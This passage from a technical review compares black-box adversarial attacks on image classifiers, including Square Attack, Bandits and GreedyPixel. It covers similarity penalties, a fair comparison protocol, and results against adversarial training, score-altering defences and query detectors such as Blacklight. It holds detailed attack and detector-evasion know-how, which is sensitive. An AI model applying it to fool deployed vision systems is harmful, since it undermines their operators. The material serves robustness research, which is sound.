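TREMBA searches a low-dimensional space built using a surrogate model. The unpenalised results for Square Attack and Bandits are close to those of Andriushchenko and colleagues, so the baselines seem sound.

The penalty increased the number of queries for every attack with a reported count, and only AutoZOOM became much less visible. Bandits scores worst on SSIM, while Square Attack scores worst on LPIPS. Li and Chen's impression of the images matches the LPIPS result. They describe the stripes of Square Attack as a serious loss of quality and the noise from Bandits as relatively easy on the eye.

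### Why the penalty does so little

Li and Chen do not explain the individual results, but the way each attack works suggests some reasons.

Square Attack changes nearly every value by the full limit from its first query, and none of its later squares restores the original pixels. The penalty can therefore only affect which of several equally strong changes the attack keeps, and it has no effect if the initial stripes already fool the classifier. The results on the other networks fit this explanation. 1 − SSIM fell from 0.279 to 0.268 on ResNet-50, where the penalised attack averaged 65 queries, but only from 0.299 to 0.292 on VGG-16, where it averaged 30. The largest drop was on Inception v3, where the attack needs the most queries.

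SignHunter also changes every value by the full limit, but it can start with the same sign for all of them. This brightens the whole image evenly, which hardly affects SSIM. The damage to SSIM comes later, as the attack flips the signs in thinner and thinner strips. An attack that ends after 450 queries has reached strips about 3.5 pixel rows high, and one that ends after 642 has reached strips of less than two rows. The penalty may have made SSIM worse by prolonging the search.

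Bandits moves every pixel value by a fixed step according to the sign of its estimated gradient, so it cannot easily leave an area unchanged. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the penalty raises its average query count from about 1,250 to 3,050.

Even the small visual gain for Bandits may not be real. If the averages cover only successful attacks, the average for the penalised version leaves out many images on which the ordinary version succeeded. If those images had an average 1 − SSIM of 0.39 in the ordinary run, dropping them would by itself lower the average from 0.343 to 0.333.

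AutoZOOM produced the least visible perturbations of the six attacks, even without the SSIM penalty. It already penalises the l2 size of the perturbation, and it keeps shrinking the perturbation after its first success, while Square Attack stops at its first success.

Since a suitable λ depends on the scale of the loss, using 10 for several attacks doesn't treat them equally either.

### How many queries similarity costs

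Li and Chen also varied λ for their own attack. They do not name the network for these results, but the row for λ = 10 matches their figures for ResNet-50:

| λ | Success rate | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.091 | 0.099 | 356 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.076 | 0.081 | 401 |
| 100 | 97.4% | 0.036 | 0.051 | 1,395 |
| 200 | 92.2% | 0.025 | 0.040 | 2,534 |
| Searched for each image | 100% | 0.009 | 0.009 | 7,678 |

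With λ = 10, distortion falls by 16% for only 13% more queries. Cutting distortion by 73% takes seven times as many queries, and the attack no longer succeeds on 7.8% of the images. The line search in the last row takes about 22 times as many queries as the attack without a penalty.

Penalising LPIPS instead of SSIM gave a similar trade-off. In the line search, each version did better on the measure it optimised. The SSIM version ended with 0.009 on both 1 − SSIM and LPIPS, while the LPIPS version ended with 0.015 on 1 − SSIM and 0.005 on LPIPS.

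A much simpler penalty, on the number of changed pixels, worked nearly as well. With it, Li and Chen's attack reached a 1 − SSIM of 0.077 on ResNet-50, with a 99.5% success rate and an average of 536 queries. Penalising the l2 norm gave 0.110, which is worse than using no penalty. This is odd, because every changed pixel moves by the same amount in this version of the attack, so the l2 norm depends almost entirely on how many pixels change. The unexplained difference between the two penalties is larger than the whole gain from setting λ to 10, so the small differences in these results deserve little weight.

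### Most of the gain comes from the sampling

Without any penalty, Li and Chen's attack has a 1 − SSIM of 0.091 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.279 for Square Attack. Adding the penalty at λ = 10 lowers it by a further 0.015, so more than 90% of the difference between the penalized attack and Square Attack comes from how the two generate changes. But Li and Chen's attack needs more queries, averaging 356 against Square Attack's 62.

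Li and Chen's attack starts from the untouched photograph and at first leaves a third of the redrawn pixels unchanged, so twenty accepted squares that do not overlap would alter only about 13% of the pixels. They measured the same share in the version that penalised the number of changed pixels.

Replacing the learned probabilities with a normal distribution, as in NAttack, raised 1 − SSIM from 0.076 to 0.118 at the same λ. It also raised the CIEDE2000 colour distance from 0.74 to 5.94, probably because normal noise changes almost every pixel.

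Square Attack's colour distance on ResNet-50 is 9.4, about 13 times that of Li and Chen's attack. Part of this gap may come from colour, because Li and Chen's attack adds the same noise to all three channels, which makes a pixel lighter or darker without tinting it much. Shifting a mid-grey pixel by 0.05 in every channel gives a CIEDE2000 distance of about 4.6, roughly half of Square Attack's, so grey noise might account for a factor of two. If the score is an average over pixels, most of the rest would be because Li and Chen's attack leaves most pixels unchanged.

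Restricting the changes to the background helped less. The attacker could alter only pixels outside ImageNet's bounding box for the object and had up to 40,000 queries. The attack still succeeded on 90% to 95% of images, which shows how much classifiers rely on context, but it needed an average of 3,100 to 4,300 queries. LPIPS improved on all three networks, while 1 − SSIM improved slightly on two and got slightly worse on VGG-16.

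### Lowering the perturbation limit instead

Li and Chen's comparison omits an obvious baseline, Square Attack with a smaller ε, such as 4/255. At that ε, Square Attack averaged 652 queries on ResNet-50.

The SSIM formula for stripes roughly estimates how similar those images would be. If stripes of ±0.05 alone produced the average 1 − SSIM of 0.279 that Li and Chen measured, stripes of ±4/255 would give an average between about 0.04 (if all patches are equally textured) and 0.08 (if some are completely flat and the others very textured). This estimate ignores the squares, but the range includes the 0.076 that Li and Chen's attack reached with 401 queries. Much of that attack's apparent advantage over Square Attack may therefore come from comparing them at the same ε, since Square Attack uses the limit everywhere and Li and Chen's attack uses it on only a small part of the image.

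In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), Square Attack succeeded on all 100 selected images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper's own method, which optimises a smoothed version of the loss, made smaller and less noticeable changes on all three datasets but succeeded less often on ImageNet. The two attacks had different objectives and stopping rules, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the search method.

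### What people see

Li and Chen also asked ten people to compare images. Each person judged 100 sets containing an original image, a version from Li and Chen's attack and a version from a rival attack. They found Li and Chen's version less distorted 82.1% of the time and the rival version less distorted 7.9% of the time, and they saw no difference 10.0% of the time.

This is a clear preference, but Li and Chen used the version with the line search, which averages more than 7,000 queries, while Square Attack averaged between 30 and 237. The test therefore doesn't show which attack looks better after the same number of queries, or whether people would notice the changes made by the version with λ = 10, which uses fewer queries. Li and Chen also pooled all the rival attacks, so the result doesn't show how any one of them compares.

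Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, collected separate ratings for four attacks at an l-infinity limit of 0.05. The attacks tried to make a classifier label cats as dogs. In a survey of 127 people, participants scored each image from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible):

| Attack | Share of ratings of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|
| SimBA, cosines | 82.3% |
| ECLIPSE | 62.6% |
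| SimBA, pixels | 27.2% |
| Square Attack | 8.9% |

ECLIPSE, the study's own attack, blurs its gradient estimates and uses a surrogate model to decide where to sample. The cosine version of SimBA received scores very similar to those for unaltered images, while more than half the ratings for Square Attack were "very much visible".

The attacks had the same limit but probably used very different amounts of it. In Guo and colleagues' untargeted tests, the cosine version's average l2 length would change each value by about 2 levels out of 255 if spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, compared with nearly 13 for Square Attack. The cosine version's broad waves are also smoother than Square Attack's stripes.

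In a separate test at a limit of 0.1, Panebianco and colleagues found that Square Attack and the cosine version of SimBA needed fewer queries than the other two attacks. An attack can therefore be fairly efficient without being conspicuous, although SimBA often fails on hard images.

*GreedyPixel* describes an attack that changes one pixel at a time, tries all eight full-strength colours for it and keeps the best. A surrogate decides the order of the pixels. Thirty people judged 50 images per attack and dataset, with a limit of 4/255:

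| Dataset and attack | Attack success rate | Average SSIM | Judged indistinguishable from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MCG | 99.5% | 0.978 | 8 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10, GreedyPixel | 100% | 0.995 | 47 of 50 |
| ImageNet, GFCS | 42.2% | 0.978 | 43 of 50 |
| ImageNet, GreedyPixel | 60.0% | about 1 | 49 of 50 |

MCG and GFCS both use surrogates and have the same average SSIM here, yet people found 16% of the images from one indistinguishable from the originals and 86% from the other. An SSIM threshold that works for small CIFAR-10 images may therefore be wrong for ImageNet. GreedyPixel produces high-quality images, but on ImageNet it averaged 13,152 queries and failed on 40% of images.

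### The ranking changes in another search space

Restricting the search can also change which standard attack works best. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* runs six standard attacks on the compressed code of a diffusion model instead of pixels. The attacker alters the code between the last five steps of image generation, and the remaining steps turn each alteration into natural-looking content.

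The tests covered 1,000 images and 11 classifiers. With at most 360 queries per image, NES, SignHunter and ZOsignSGD (which estimates the gradient and uses only its sign to update the image) reduced average accuracy to between 21% and 24%. Average accuracy was 37.7% under Square Attack and 79.6% under SimBA. Doubling the query limit did not change this order.

The paper attributes the result to dense changes, since the three best attacks alter the whole code in every query. The original argument for Square Attack also no longer applies directly, because it was about filters that slide over pixels.

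Image quality and attack success still conflict in this space. At the larger budget, steering the diffusion model towards a competing class lowered the classifier's accuracy under ZOsignSGD from 12.1% to 6.1%, but raised FID from 59.6 to 67.4. FID measures how far the statistics of a whole set of images are from those of real photographs, so it can't be used to tell whether any one image still resembles its original.

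### Why average SSIM cannot replace a threshold

Suppose an attack counts as successful only if SSIM is at least 0.9. Li and Chen's average 1 − SSIM of 0.076 on ResNet-50 implies only that more than 24% of their images pass. Square Attack's average of 0.279 would allow up to 80% to pass if a few images were extremely distorted. Such extreme distortion is unlikely, but the averages alone don't show which attack produces more acceptable images.

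The share of attacked images above a given SSIM depends on the spread between images as well as the average. The attacked images in *RAID* have an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 24% of the images are above 0.9. With the same average and a standard deviation of 0.03, only 5% would be.

When LPIPS is averaged only over successful attacks, a method can also score better by failing on hard images, because those images aren't counted. On ResNet-50, GreedyPixel succeeded on 60% of images, with an average LPIPS of 0.0002. Its white-box version ordered the pixels better and succeeded on every image, but its average LPIPS was higher, at 0.0006.

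The usual query count doesn't help either, because it stops at the first misclassified image, which may be too distorted to pass.

### A fair comparison at equal visual quality

The curve of success rate against queries can be extended to include a similarity threshold. Let S(q, s) be the share of images for which the attack has submitted, within q queries, at least one misclassified image that is within the norm limit and has an SSIM of at least s.

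1. Fix the norm limit, the query budget and several values of s in advance, and compute SSIM with the same code for every attack. Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, also define permitted images by both an l-infinity limit and a minimum SSIM, although they enforce the second only through a penalty.
2. Relate the thresholds to harmless edits. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a near-lossless JPEG copy had an LPIPS of 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. The crop also lowered SSIM more than an attack at 8/255 did, so a strict SSIM threshold may reject changes that nobody would mind.
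3. Let every attack continue after the first misclassification until it finds an acceptable image or runs out of queries.
4. Tune λ, ε and the step size for each attack on separate images. Include the ordinary attack with a smaller ε as a baseline.
5. Report results both for attacks that enforce the threshold during the search and for ordinary attacks filtered afterwards. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) makes this distinction for white-box attacks with a cap on the largest change to any value.
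6. Plot S(q, s) against q for each threshold, with all the failures included. If average distortion is also of interest, compare it on the images where both attacks succeed.
7. Check the result with a measure that none of the attacks optimised, and with viewers who see images from each attack after the same number of queries.

Because all the attacks use the same images, a paired test can show whether a difference in success rate is likely to be due to chance. Korgialas and colleagues use McNemar's test, which considers only the images where exactly one of two attacks succeeds. If attack A alone succeeds on 30 images and attack B alone on 10, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.002 if the attacks were equally good.

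Khine and colleagues come closest to this protocol with their similarity thresholds, but they compare label-only attacks. Score-based attacks such as Square Attack would need a new stopping rule before researchers could test them the same way.

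## Results against defended classifiers

Black-box attacks can expose gradient masking. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack was probably relying on misleading gradients.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had been adversarially trained against l-infinity perturbations. Under an l2 limit of 2.5, the network still classified 36.0% of the images correctly after projected gradient descent with 100 restarts per image, but only 2.4% after Square Attack. Relying on projected gradient descent alone would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by a factor of 15.

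AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, makes this check routine. It runs three white-box attacks and Square Attack, all with fixed settings, so nobody can make a defence look good by tuning the attacks badly. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

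White-box attacks do better than black-box attacks on most adversarially trained classifiers, where the gradient is a good guide to which changes will cause an error. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested AutoAttack and 14 black-box attacks on defended ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images and an l-infinity limit of 4/255. The table gives the success rates. The first two networks listed had standard adversarial training. The third, a large vision transformer called Swin-L, also had extensive pretraining and data augmentation.

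| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 50.5% | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square Attack | 20.6% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip (label-only) | 4.6% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| TREMBA (surrogates and queries) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES (surrogates and queries) | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

Adversarial training almost completely stops TREMBA and BASES, which succeeded on 89.6% and 81.1% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50. Square Attack does best of the black-box attacks, but on the defended ResNet-50 it finds little more than a third as many adversarial examples as AutoAttack. A low success rate for Square Attack is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a classifier is robust.

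Surrogate-based attacks do so badly partly because their surrogates are ordinary networks. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES adversarially trained surrogates, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, above Square Attack's rate. One of these surrogates was a smaller Swin network with the same kind of training as the target, so an attacker with a less similar surrogate would probably gain less. The same change lowered BASES's success rate against the ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%, so an attacker needs to know whether the target is defended before choosing surrogates.

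A defense that ranks highly against AutoAttack may rank lower against black-box attacks. AutoAttack had its lowest success rate, 25.5%, on a combination of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. Several surrogate-based attacks succeeded more often against this combination than against networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect this is because the attackers' surrogates resemble the ordinary network.

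Krone and colleagues tested RIBA, the attack based on reinforcement learning, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. RIBA succeeded on 18% of 100 images, the same rate as a gradient attack with full access to the model. The result gives no sign that the classifier's gradients were misleading, which would have let RIBA succeed more often than the gradient attack. But with only 100 images, each success rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

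Adversarial training also changes how to interpret query counts. On the two adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Tariolle and Yger tested, SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of 50 images, and Square Attack with cross-entropy loss succeeded on 56% to 70%. For most images on the larger network, an attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or never did, so stopping there would still have found about two-thirds of the adversarial examples.

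### Defences that alter the scores

Adversarial training requires retraining the classifier and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Some defenders instead leave the classifier unchanged and alter the scores it returns, without changing which class scores highest. Accuracy stays the same, but the attacker can no longer tell reliably whether a change to the image has helped.

Dashed Line Defense, which Fu and colleagues presented in February 2026, changes only the score of the top class. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6. If the true margin lies a distance m above the bottom of its interval, the attacker sees one of two values, also measured from the bottom:

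high: 1.8 + 0.7 · m

low: 1.8 − 0.3 · m

The defence alternates between the two formulas in bands 0.12 wide. In the lowest interval, this gives for example:

| True margin | Formula | Margin the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | low | 0.60 |
| 3.90 | high | 4.53 |
| 3.05 | low | 0.89 |

When an image's true margin is 4.00, the attacker sees 0.60. Every image in the interval with a lower true margin appears to have a larger one, so ordinary random search rejects them all. The search can continue only if a single change takes the true margin from 4.00 to below zero.

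Fu and colleagues tested the defence with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They also ran three versions of the attack adapted to such defences. AAA, short for "adversarial attack on attackers", is a score-altering defence from 2022 that distorts the margin in a more regular way. The table gives the accuracy left on a WideResNet-50:

| Defence | Standard Square Attack | Worst of the four versions |
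|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise added to the input | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The 60.9% accuracy is limited evidence for Dashed Line Defense, because the version of the attack used is weak against any classifier. It left 58.1% accuracy even with no defence. The defence therefore hardly hindered this version, and a better adapted attack might do much more damage.

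The gradient-confusion defence, which Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the classifier's own gradient to adjust the probabilities returned for each query, so that the loss an attacker computes from them has a gradient pointing away from the true one. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, a small random step changes the true and apparent losses in opposite directions with probability θ/π. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged about 25 to 28 degrees during Square Attack, so about one small step in seven would mislead the attacker. That seems too few to stop a random search, so much of the effect probably comes from Square Attack's large steps, which this calculation does not cover.

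Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the success rates were:

| Attack and norm | No defence | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits, l-infinity | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| Bandits, l2 | 82.7% | 0.9% |
| SignHunter, l-infinity | 99.0% | 14.5% |
| Square Attack, l-infinity | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| Square Attack, l2 | 87.8% | 4.2% |
| BruSLe (few pixels, any colour) | 79.8% | 38.6% |

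The defence works against both gradient estimation and random search, and is much more effective under the l2 limit than under the l-infinity limit. Under the l-infinity limit, Square Attack's average query count over successful attacks fell from 112 to 11, so the remaining successes are probably mostly on images that are misclassified after very few queries, before the misleading scores can affect the search.

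Plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of ImageNet images against a defended vision transformer, while two adapted attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1%. These adaptations did not suit the defence. One of them averages repeated answers, which cannot help against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same image. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the defence would perform against a better-suited attack.

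Neither defence lowers accuracy, but both make the scores less useful to honest users. Dashed Line Defense shows a margin of 0.60 instead of 4.00, which in a two-class problem would lower the confidence from 98% to 65%. The gradient-confusion defence shifted the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, the most of the five defences compared, so about 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others. The 0.58 total exceeds the nominal limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after applying the limit. Neither paper measures calibration, which is how well a stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. The gradient-confusion defence also makes each answer take about 15% longer.

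Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence makes no difference to label-only attacks. The same must be true of gradient confusion, since it doesn't change the label. Altering the scores may therefore only raise the number of queries an attacker needs from dozens to the hundreds that ADBA-md needs, so a test of such a defence should include a strong label-only attack. Researchers who use Square Attack to look for a misleading gradient should run it on the unaltered scores, because a score-altering defence can hide the problem from both gradient-based and score-based attacks.

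### Detectors that compare queries

A service can also look for the nearly identical images that most attackers submit. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, describe a detector that does this without storing the images:

1. Round the pixel values to steps of 50 levels, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Write the image as a list and slide a window along it, 20 values long for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. Convert the content of each window into a number with a secret one-way function.
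3. Keep the 50 numbers that come first in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
4. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of them with any earlier query.

Two nearly identical images share most of their windows, and therefore most of their fingerprints. Comparing a query with 100,000 earlier ones takes a few milliseconds.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested the Blacklight defense on four datasets against five attacks, including NES, Parsimonious and HopSkipJump. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It flagged 95% to 100% of the queries from each attack except Boundary Attack, for which it flagged 62% to 95%. On ImageNet, it detected Boundary Attack after an average of 48 queries and the others after 2 to 7. When the service refused flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, but the harmless queries were separate pictures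 from standard datasets.

Real users also submit similar images, such as successive frames from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, from June 2026, adds a second check to distinguish these from attacks. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the class probabilities tend to follow a pattern over time. The detector first finds groups of at least 15 similar queries, then runs a statistical test for such a pattern.

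The paper compares it with Blacklight on 100 sequences of each kind, each made up of 50 ImageNet queries. The table gives the number flagged. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings chosen for the highest overall accuracy.

| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One image with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
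| Camera frames | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning removed Blacklight's false alarms, but it then missed more than half the attacks.

The paper's second test mixed attack queries into a long stream of photographs and camera frames. The new detector had a detection rate of 1.00 on both datasets. Its false-alarm rate, the share of flagged queries that were harmless, was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. Blacklight's detection rates were 0.97 and 0.91, and its false-alarm rates were 0.31 and 0.42. Blacklight's original false-alarm figure of under 0.1% is not comparable, because it is the share of harmless queries that were flagged. If the ImageNet stream held 1,000 attack queries and 7,000 harmless ones, as the description suggests, the new detector flagged about 0.9% of the harmless queries and Blacklight about 9%.

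Because its second check takes time, the new detector needed about 20 queries on average to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. It requires 15 queries, and the typical Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50 finishes before then. The detector is therefore better suited to stopping long attacks, including most label-only ones, than to stopping the fastest score-based ones.

Such detectors are also less effective against attackers who know about them. Blacklight withstood several adapted attacks in its original evaluation, but later ones were more successful. In the 2026 tests on 20 ImageNet images, an adapted HopSkipJump succeeded against Blacklight on 35% of images, using about 23,000 queries on average, and an adapted Boundary Attack succeeded on 55%, using about 41,000. Neither succeeded against the new detector's similarity check within 50,000 queries. However, seeing no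 successes on only 20 images is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.
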